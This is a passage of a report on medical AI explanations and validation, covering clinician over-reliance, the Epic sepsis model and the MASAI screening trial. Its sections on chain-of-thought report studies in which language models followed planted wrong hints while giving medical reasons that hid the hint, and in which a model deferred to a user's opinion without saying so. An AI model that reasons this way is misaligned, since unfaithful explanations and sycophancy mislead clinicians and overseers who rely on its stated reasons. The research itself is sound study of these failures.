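Some clinicians may not look at the explanation. A clinician interviewed for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, might open an explanation if the model's risk rating differed from their own, but probably not if the two matched. Someone who works this way will miss any error they share with the model.

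Most of the model errors that clinicians miss can be in cases they also get wrong without the model. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 5,264 AI-assisted diagnoses. The model was wrong in 120 of them, and the pathologist gave the same wrong answer in 93 of those. In 81 of the 93, the pathologists had also been wrong without the model. The advice replaced a correct diagnosis in only 12 cases, mainly because the model was rarely wrong.

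### Relying on the model at the right time

Ideally, clinicians would follow a model when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. That is hard to apply to a measurement such as the age of a fetus, where no estimate is exactly right. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, therefore compared the model's estimate with the clinician's own first estimate:

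- Appropriate reliance means moving towards the model's estimate when it is the more accurate of the two, or not doing so when it isn't.
- Over-reliance means moving towards a less accurate estimate.
- Under-reliance means not moving towards a more accurate one.

Suppose a fetus is 200 days old. A sonographer first estimates 180 days, and the model estimates 195. If the sonographer then moves towards 195, that is appropriate reliance, and staying at 180 is under-reliance. If the model had estimated 230 days, moving towards its estimate would be over-reliance.

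Researchers at the University of Oxford ran the study online with nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar. The participants estimated gestational age from 65 ultrasound images of the fetal head, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation matched parts of the image with similar-looking parts of training images.

| Measure | Alone | With the model's estimate | With the estimate and an explanation |
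|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The model's estimates made the participants much more accurate. Adding explanations raised their confidence but did not significantly change their error or their reliance on the model. The effect of explanations on accuracy varied widely between participants. Six became more accurate, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. Nothing the researchers knew about the participants beforehand, including their experience, predicted who would benefit.

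One participant whose error grew by 4.4 days wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". The explanations had put this person off a model whose average error, 9.4 days, was lower than that of most participants. A clinician who rejects a model because its reasons look odd may therefore not have caught an error.

Ten people are too few to estimate how common such reactions are. Sonographers normally work out gestational age from measurements, not by eye, so they may have deferred to the model more than they would in their usual work. All ten completed the stages in the same order, so practice could explain part of the small improvement at the end.

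### Lay people and doctors looking at skin

A larger study compared several types of explanation. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs. The AI was wrong about two of them. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence. Some people also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images.

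| What participants saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right (points) | Change when it was wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanations helped most when the AI was right, but they also did the most damage when it was wrong. GPT-4V wrote them to support predictions from a separate image classifier, so they were not based on what the classifier had used. For example, when the classifier mistook a mole for a melanoma, the explanation included "The shape of one half does not match the other half". This is a warning sign of melanoma, and a lay person could easily believe it applied to an ambiguous photograph.

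The study also included 153 primary care physicians, who had the harder task of naming a skin condition from a photograph without a list of options. When they worked alone, their first answer was correct for only 11.5% of the images. AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points overall. The plain prediction helped most and the written explanation least, though the difference between them was not statistically significant. Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy.

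Xu, Hu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to the AI's errors. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes Xu's explanation that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it. That explanation may be right, but a group that gets 11.5% of answers right can't become much less accurate. Better evidence comes from 320 medical students who did the same task and were more likely than the physicians to defer to the AI. More physicians deferred completely when they saw the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis, and the increase was largest, at 19 points, among those who saw written explanations.

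Wrong suggestions can make even expert clinicians much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience gave some protection, but not enough to make up for an unvalidated model.

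Training in using AI doesn't remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course. They could consult ChatGPT about six fictitious patients, and about 70% did. Those whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct advice.

### A trial in which explanations helped

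In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found a benefit among 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone, and three other groups received GPT-4's advice in different forms.

| Form of advice | Accuracy of GPT-4's first diagnosis | Radiologists' gain over working alone (points) | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
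|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 (not significant) | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses with reasons | 65% | +2.5 (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | +12.2 | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the reasons given for the wrong diagnosis were correct. Radiologists given step-by-step explanations were 7.2 points more accurate than those given short answers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues think the explanations helped radiologists identify GPT-4's errors. The last column supports this only in the comparison with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step explanations as with short answers, which gave hardly any reasons.

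Part of the benefit probably came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to explain its reasoning step by step raised its accuracy by five percentage points. Among patients for whom GPT-4's diagnosis and reasons were equally correct in every group, the explanations had no significant effect. However, this analysis excluded the patients for whom the advice could make the most difference, and a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured the step-by-step format. The explanations may therefore have helped radiologists accept correct advice, but there is little sign that the explanations helped them reject errors more often than short answers did.

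Other evidence is mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, rated only eight studies at low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% when they also had heat maps. The last increase was not significant. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a more favourable study, in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. Another review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that explanations often increased trust in accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, but that clinicians often could not reliably tell which individual recommendations to trust.

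### When the model writes its own explanation

A SHAP value or a heat map is calculated from the model, whereas a language model's explanation is more text from the same model. The model generates each piece of text to fit what came before. It learned to do this from huge amounts of human writing, including medical explanations, so it tends to produce the kind of reasons a doctor would give for a diagnosis. This process doesn't guarantee that those reasons match the calculations that produced the diagnosis.

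If the model gives its answer first, the reasons that follow cannot have influenced it. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can influence the answer because it becomes part of the model's input. But the model may also reach an answer directly from the question and then produce reasoning that leads to it. A clinician cannot tell which happened by reading the text.

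A model's explanation can be equally convincing whether its answer is right or wrong. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, with 257 medical students in China who each chose medication for 15 patients. The students received advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73.4% of the time, and some also saw its reasons. Seeing the reasons made students 6.3 points more accurate when the advice was right, but 4.9 points less accurate and more confident when it was wrong.

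Showing the model's uncertainty did not solve the problem. Some students saw advice such as "70% medication B, 30% medication A" instead of a single recommendation. When the advice was wrong, adding reasons lowered this group's performance by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 points for those who saw a single recommendation.

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 111 less advanced students. Misleading explanations significantly reduced their accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it. According to EndoAI (2026), the students had not yet begun their main clinical rotations, and those without explanations got only 21% of the exam questions right, when guessing among the five options would give 20%. The result is therefore weak evidence about qualified doctors. However, *AI Consilium*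 (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations from a language model made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained a notable number of errors.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can add a hint to a question to test whether a model's stated reasons leave something out. If the hint changes the answer, a complete account of the model's reasons would include it.

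In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and added a sentence to each saying that a particular wrong option was correct.

| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Fall in accuracy (points) | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 | 51% |
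| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 | Almost never |

All three models now have more capable successors. Models trained to follow instructions may also treat such an explicit hint as something they should accept. But two of the models gave medical reasons for the wrong answer and hardly ever mentioned that it came from the hint, which is a more serious problem for a clinician.

In a hospital, the hint could be a colleague's provisional diagnosis in the patient's notes. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested 21 models with and without a clinician's comments. Every model was less likely to include the correct diagnosis in its top three when the comments were misleading, and more likely when they came from an expert. If a doctor enters a suspected diagnosis and the model agrees, even a well-argued agreement is therefore not an independent second opinion.

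Researchers disagree about what a missing hint proves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. It also points out that a model may mention a hint while checking its answer even if the hint had no influence, so searching the text for the hint can be misleading. *Thought Branches* (2025) considers the possibility that a hint slightly biases many steps in the reasoning without ever appearing in it. Each step could then affect the answer, but the clinician would still not learn what had biased them all in the same direction.

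Training may reduce such omissions. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives an example in which a model changed its answer to an ethics question to match the user's opinion. Before the training, its reasoning did not mention that opinion. Afterwards, the model first argued for its original answer and then said it was deferring to the user. The example is not medical, but a doctor could make much better use of that kind of explanation.

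### Changing a medical detail

Another test is to change a detail in the question and check whether the model's reasoning reflects the change. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, took questions from four medical datasets and reversed a finding ("reports fever" became "does not report fever"), swapped words such as "mild" and "severe", or altered the patient's age or sex. In one example, they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form. The model's reasoning was still about acute mountain sickness, and the model chose the same drug.

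They tested 14 models but had the full reasoning for only 11. The table gives the average results for those 11, and two of its four figures were calculated from the other two.

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The study's main result, 72.9%, is not a rate of wrong answers, because two clinicians reviewed 197 of the altered questions and judged the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of them. A model could also have taken the new detail into account without writing it down. The 16.6% is a clearer failure, because in those cases the change affected the answer and the reasoning did not mention it.

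Xu, Gao and colleagues also altered the reasoning, for example by deleting a step, and had the models continue from there. The median change in accuracy was about zero. The models generally did no better when they wrote out their reasoning than when they answered directly. The team therefore calls the reasoning "decorative", meaning it does not drive the answer. This is a weaker claim than calling it unfaithful, which would mean it misdescribes how the model reached the answer.

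The 11 models were small (7 to 14 billion parameters) and much weaker than today's best. Multiple-choice questions may also need less reasoning than a complicated patient's case. For three commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, the team had only the answers, which fit the same pattern but could not confirm it. The results are a good reason for a hospital to test the explanations of any model it plans to use, but the percentages may not apply to that model.

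### Looking inside medical models

Some researchers study the model's internal values instead of its written explanation. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents these values as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They hope each feature will correspond to one recognisable concept, such as a finding on an X-ray.

Sparse autoencoders work to some extent for medical images. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) found that ten features recovered 87.8% of the performance that the full set of internal values gave on later tasks. A language model judged whether the features matched single concepts. *MedSAE* (2025) used a similar approach on MedCLIP, a model that links medical images with text, and had a language model name the features. The paper notes that medical experts still need to check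 them, and that the results might not carry over to other models, hospitals or patient groups.

Internal features can also help investigate a specific fault. *PSF-Med* (2026) examined why MedGemma, Google's medical model for images and text, sometimes changes its answer when a question is merely reworded. The researchers looked for the layer whose values best predicted these changes and broke those values down into features, about 77 of which were active for each piece of text. This approach could eventually show developers which part of a model to repair.

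So far, these studies have described the features inside a model but have not tested whether seeing them helps clinicians make better decisions. Even a feature that clearly stands for "enlarged heart" may be active for a patient whose heart is normal.

### The benefit depends on the model's accuracy

The experiments with medical students and lay people make it possible to calculate roughly when an explanation is worth showing. Let p be the share of cases in which the model is right. In the study by Khanna and colleagues, the average effect of showing reasons, in percentage points, is

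6.3p − 4.9(1 − p)

If the model is right 73.4% of the time, this is a gain of 3.3 points. The gain disappears at about 44%, and below that the explanations do harm. For lay people judging moles, adding a written explanation to a plain prediction increased the benefit by 4.8 points when the AI was right and the harm by 6.5 points when it was wrong. The explanation therefore helped only if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

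These thresholds will differ for other tasks and users, and they assume that people would react the same way to a less accurate model. But the calculation shows that the argument for accepting a model with limited validation is circular. The hospital would rely on explanations because it doesn't know how accurate the model is on its patients, but it would need to know that accuracy to tell whether the explanations help or harm. The model could also be accurate overall but wrong about most patients in a small group, and convincing explanations would then increase the harm to those patients.

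Explanations shown at the point of care therefore cannot replace any part of validation. They may still help a clinician notice an error, especially if the clinician has already reached a diagnosis independently. Evaluators need to measure how often this happens by comparing clinicians' decisions, made with and without the explanations, against the patients' confirmed diagnoses.

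## What does formal validation establish that an explanation cannot?

Formal validation compares a model's predictions with patient outcomes, so it can measure errors that an explanation does not reveal. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (Zhang, Xu and Smith, 2026) describes a model that predicts which intensive care patients will develop an *E. coli* infection. SHAP ranked sex, age, sepsis, sedative use and potassium as its main predictors, a list that many clinicians would accept. The model's AUC was 0.745, which Zhang and colleagues consider modest for clinical use. A hospital could not have told from the list whether the AUC was 0.65 or 0.85.

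The main kinds of study test different parts of what "reliable" means.

| Study | Claims it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| External validation on stored records | Ranking and calibration, and patient groups with enough cases | Performance on live data; any effect on care |
| Silent trial | The same claims on the hospital's live data, and stability while the trial lasts | What staff would do with the output |
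| Prospective validation with the output visible | The same claims under a plan fixed in advance, in everyday use | Whether patients do better than they would without the model |
| Randomised trial | Whether using the model improves care | Whether other versions and hospitals would get the same result |

### External validation of the first Epic model

External validation usually starts with stored records. Researchers define the outcome and compare it with the model's scores. The history of the Epic sepsis model shows how much the result can depend on that definition.

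Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. Their 2021 study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, reported an AUC of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64) and poor calibration. The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%.

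The team also measured what the model added to ordinary care. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

Epic and the Michigan team measured the model's accuracy differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US federal agencies, and counted an alert as a success only if it came before a clinician acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that mattered to patients. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports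 that Epic disputed the study.

A later Michigan study measured the effect of timing more directly in about 77,000 adult inpatients, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. The table gives the AUCs from the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

| Predictions included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All predictions during the stay | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
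| Only those before a clinician ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

The model ranked patients well only after clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis, when a warning is least useful. The model's use of antibiotics as a predictor had already raised this concern, and these AUCs quantify it.

External validation also has limits. It can miss a shortcut that works equally well at the new hospital, and stored records may differ from the data the model receives in routine use.

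### How many patients a validation needs

Suppose a hospital wants to measure the sensitivity of its sepsis alert, the true sensitivity is 80%, and the study includes 100 patients with sepsis. The standard error is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.04

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 8 percentage points, either way. About 95 in 100 studies of this size would measure a sensitivity between 72% and 88%.

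If 5% of admissions involve sepsis, the hospital needs 2,000 admissions to find 100 cases. At 50 admissions a day, that takes 40 days, plus the time to confirm who had sepsis. The confidence interval narrows with the square root of the number of cases, so halving its width takes 400 cases, or 8,000 admissions over 160 days.

A common rule of thumb asks for at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 validation studies of a perfectly calibrated Covid-19 model, each with 100 patients, about 43 of whom got worse. For patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk ranged from about 60% to 100%. A hospital that relied on a single study this small could easily have rejected a sound model.

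Riley and colleagues recommend a separate calculation for each of four measures:

- the AUC
- the number of observed cases divided by the number predicted
- the calibration slope, which is 1 if the predicted risks are spread correctly and below 1 if they are too extreme
- net benefit, which weighs the cases a model finds against its false alarms

Researchers decide how precise each of the four measures has to be, calculate the sample size each one requires, and use the largest as the minimum for the study. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) adds formulas for sensitivity and other measures that depend on an alert threshold.

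The next table applies these formulas to the same hospital, assuming a well-calibrated model with a true AUC of 0.80. For each measure, it shows the range in which about 95% of studies' estimates would fall.

| Measure | True value | 100 cases, 40 days | 400 cases, 160 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 72–88% | 76–84% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.76–0.84 | 0.78–0.82 |
| Observed cases ÷ predicted cases | 1 | 0.83–1.21 | 0.91–1.10 |
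| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.81–1.19 | 0.91–1.09 |

The slope figures are approximate because they are based on the assumption that the log-odds of the predictions are normally distributed, both in patients with sepsis and in those without. Riley and colleagues would use this assumption only as a last resort.

With 100 cases, the hospital would get a fairly good estimate of the AUC. It would learn much less about calibration, since even a perfectly calibrated model could seem to predict a fifth too many or too few cases. Whittle and colleagues suggest that the confidence interval for sensitivity should be no more than 10 percentage points wide, which would take 246 cases, or about 98 days at this hospital. Estimating the ratio of observed to predicted cases to within about 10% would take around 400 cases, or more than five months.

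Sample size calculations for a validation study require a guess about how well the model will perform, which is what the study is meant to find out. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) builds the uncertainty in that guess into the calculation. In its example of a Covid-19 model, the calibration slope determined the final sample size of 1,181 patients.

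Results for individual patient groups take the longest. If 10 of the 100 sepsis patients belong to a particular ethnic group, the estimate of that group's sensitivity has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. Collecting 100 cases from that group would take 400 days.

### Silent trials of the second Epic model

Epic released the second version of its model in 2022, and health systems can train it on their own patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested it silently at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern US.

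The team trained the model on about 250,000 earlier encounters and used Riley's method to calculate the minimum sample size. The trial ran from March to August 2024 and covered 198,494 encounters. Afterwards, the team compared the scores with three standard definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
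| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The patients and their scores were the same in all three rows. Before comparing two published AUCs for sepsis, a hospital therefore needs to check that both studies defined sepsis the same way.

The choice of patients made an even larger difference. In 68.1% of encounters, the patient went home from the emergency department, and very few of these patients had sepsis. Giving these patients low scores can raise a model's AUC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was only 0.75.

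At a threshold score of 9, the model flagged 82.4% of the Sepsis-3 cases, with a median warning of 3.4 hours. It also flagged 21.2% of all encounters, so staff would have had to assess about nine patients to find one with sepsis. Calibration was relatively poor, and a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk.

Whether nine assessments per case is acceptable depends on how many false alarms the hospital would accept to find one case. Net benefit divides the false alarms by that number and subtracts the result from the cases found. In the earlier invented ward of 100 patients, the higher alert threshold finds 6 cases and raises 14 false alarms, while the lower one finds 9 cases and raises 41. If the hospital would accept four false alarms per case, the higher threshold has a net benefit of 6 − 14/4 = 2.5 cases. The lower one has 9 − 41/4 = −1.25, which is worse than having no alert. If the hospital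 would accept 20 false alarms per case, the lower threshold is better, at 6.95 against 5.3. Dutta and colleagues found that the Epic model had a net benefit only where false alarms did little harm.

They also checked whether the second version still relied on clinicians' suspicions. The AUC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when they counted only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test. A lactate order is also a sign of suspicion, so their conclusion that the model performs as well before clinicians recognise sepsis is too broad.

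In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, researchers at Tufts Medicine, a three-hospital system near Boston, used silent scores to test the second version without local training. At the threshold Epic recommends for a first evaluation, sensitivity was 67.1% in patients over 69 and 35.2% in those under 34. The younger group had only 54 cases, so its 95% interval is wide, from roughly 22% to 48%, but even the upper end is well below the figure for older patients.

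The Tufts team also simulated muting the alert for eight hours after it fires, a common remedy for excessive alerts. The AUC by single prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53. An early false alarm could silence a later alert, closer to the onset of sepsis. A hospital that validated the model without muting and then switched muting on would be using an alert system it had not tested.

Silent trials can detect drift if they run long enough, and Dutta and colleagues found none in their weekly results over almost six months. But staff never see the alerts, so these trials cannot show whether anyone would act on them.

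### Prospective validation with the alerts switched on

In the prospective 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, four health systems had trained the second version on their own patients and switched their live alerts to it. They kept the first version running in the background, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients. To make the sites comparable, the researchers set each threshold so that the alert caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

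| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

The second version did better than the first at every site. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for the second version, so this time the developer's figures were close to the independent results. The second version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the team counted only scores recorded before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

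One exclusion makes the sensitivity look higher than it would be in practice. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. The researchers therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that period. These patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so an alert that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches about 42% of all sepsis cases.

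The study also compared the model's performance across patient groups by age, sex, race and ethnicity. It varied with how common sepsis was in each group, but the researchers saw no major differences beyond that.

Visible alerts can make a sepsis model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues found that the sepsis rate stayed about the same after each site changed versions, which makes a large distortion less likely. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts.

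Another problem is that the study's definition of sepsis counts only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics. If the model and the clinicians both missed a patient with sepsis, the study would record the model's low score as correct, and a larger sample would not fix this.

None of the four systems had a comparison group without alerts, so the study could not show whether the model saved lives. Dutta and colleagues cite one study that points to a benefit: the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced an alert based on the Epic model. But that study compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. If greater awareness led staff to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate among sepsis patients would have fallen even without any additional patients surviving.

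### A randomised trial in breast cancer screening

Random assignment addresses this problem because the two groups differ only by chance and in whether clinicians use the model. MASAI, one of the largest such trials of medical AI, took place in Sweden's breast screening programme. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report its main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

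Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, a model gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The model also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. These cancers tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. The table also includes the number of interval cancers from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* and the detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

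| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than standard screening, which the researchers had defined in advance as a rate of interval cancers at most 20% higher. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the trial succeeded. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University announced the results as "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the counts, but the difference could be due to chance.

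The precision of this ratio depends mainly on the number of cancers, as in the sepsis calculation. There were only 175 interval cancers among almost 106,000 women. If the ratio stayed at 0.88, a trial would need more than five times as many women for the confidence interval to exclude 1. Even the increase in cancers found at screening took time to confirm. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, it just missed statistical significance in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women.

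The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, which for the AI group is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If this group had had as many interval cancers as the other, its sensitivity would still have been 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, some of which might never have harmed the women. The European panel thinks a real benefit is more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. These results do not show whether fewer women will die of breast cancer.

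The clearest benefit was a 44% drop in the radiologists' workload without a significant rise in false positives. Breast radiologists are in short supply, so a screening programme could reasonably adopt the AI on this evidence alone.

A heat map could not have shown these results, because they depend partly on how radiologists used the scores and marks. The trial tested the whole arrangement, so it cannot separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks. It also took nearly five years, from the start of recruitment in April 2021 to the main results in January 2026.

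### Good discrimination without a change in care

A model can rank patients well and still make no difference to them. For example, much of the first Epic model's high AUC over the whole stay came from scores after clinicians had begun to act. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues, 2026) reviews machine learning models that predict whether a patient will survive heart surgery. In a study of more than 220,000 adults, the best models had an AUC of about 0.83 for death in hospital, compared with about 0.82 for EuroSCORE II, an established risk score based on regression. The new models were no better calibrated, and the researchers who tested them expected only a modest clinical effect.

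Surgeons have mostly kept the established scores. Magouliotis and colleagues attribute this more to missing evidence than to conservatism, because most studies of the new models report little besides discrimination. Surgeons use the predicted risk to decide whether to offer an operation and what to tell the patient. If a poorly calibrated model overestimates that risk, some patients who would benefit from surgery may not get it.

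Few hospitals have adopted the new models, so nobody has measured whether they would improve survival. A better AUC alone is not a reason to expect that they would.

### How many authorised devices have prospective evidence

Trials like MASAI are rare. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for evidence on each of the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025.

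| Evidence | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

Patient-centred outcomes include death, serious illness, quality of life and the ability to manage everyday activities. Of the 34 trials, 28 used accuracy or another indirect measure as their main outcome, and three measured effects on workflow. Nine trials enrolled fewer than 100 people, and only nine reported separate results for any patient group. In radiology, which accounts for 1,059 of the devices, the researchers found just three trials.

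The figure of 34 prospective trials may be too high or too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues call all 34 prospective, but their own breakdown lists four as retrospective. They found the trials through registration numbers in the FDA's summaries, so they could easily have missed trials that began after a device was authorised or that independent groups ran. The count is therefore better evidence of what manufacturers had shown by authorisation than of everything researchers know now. Devices without a registered trial may also have undergone other kinds of testing.

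*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered 691 devices authorised up to 2023 and found reports of a randomised trial for six. Of the 305 devices with information on how the data were collected, 252 had purely retrospective data. A hospital that buys an authorised device should therefore not assume that anyone has tested its effect on patients.

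### One version, one population, one period

Even a good validation study has a limited scope. The AUC of 0.63 from Michigan applies to the first version of the Epic model and is no reason to reject the second. It remains relevant to the organisations that still use the first version.

Local training complicates this further because it gives each health system a slightly different model. All four systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had trained the second version on their own data, so the results do not show how it performs without local training. The Tufts study tested only the version without local training. To tell which study applies, a hospital needs to know whether its model was trained locally.

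Results also differ between hospitals that use the same version. At Emory, a threshold score of 37 caught 60% of the sepsis cases. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch the same share, so a hospital like Michigan that copied Emory's setting would miss many more patients. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of the first version at nine hospitals in one network. Its researchers concluded that sepsis models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients.

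The MASAI results apply to one AI system in a Swedish programme where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a country where only one radiologist does, the AI would have to be compared with a single reading, and it would probably reduce radiologists' workload less. If the vendor has updated the software since the trial, the results apply to the older version.

Wong and colleagues advise every health system that adopts the Epic model to validate it locally. A hospital with 50 admissions a day will need at least several weeks of data to do this, and will need to repeat the validation when the model, the patients or clinical practice changes.

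## Can explanations show that a model in use is getting worse?

A validation study measures past performance, so a hospital also needs a way to notice when its model is getting worse. Feature attributions are attractive because an analyst can recalculate them every week without waiting for outcomes. They pick up some changes, but they can also shift when accuracy is steady, and an analyst who relies on them can miss a real drop in accuracy.

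### Why performance is hard to track after launch

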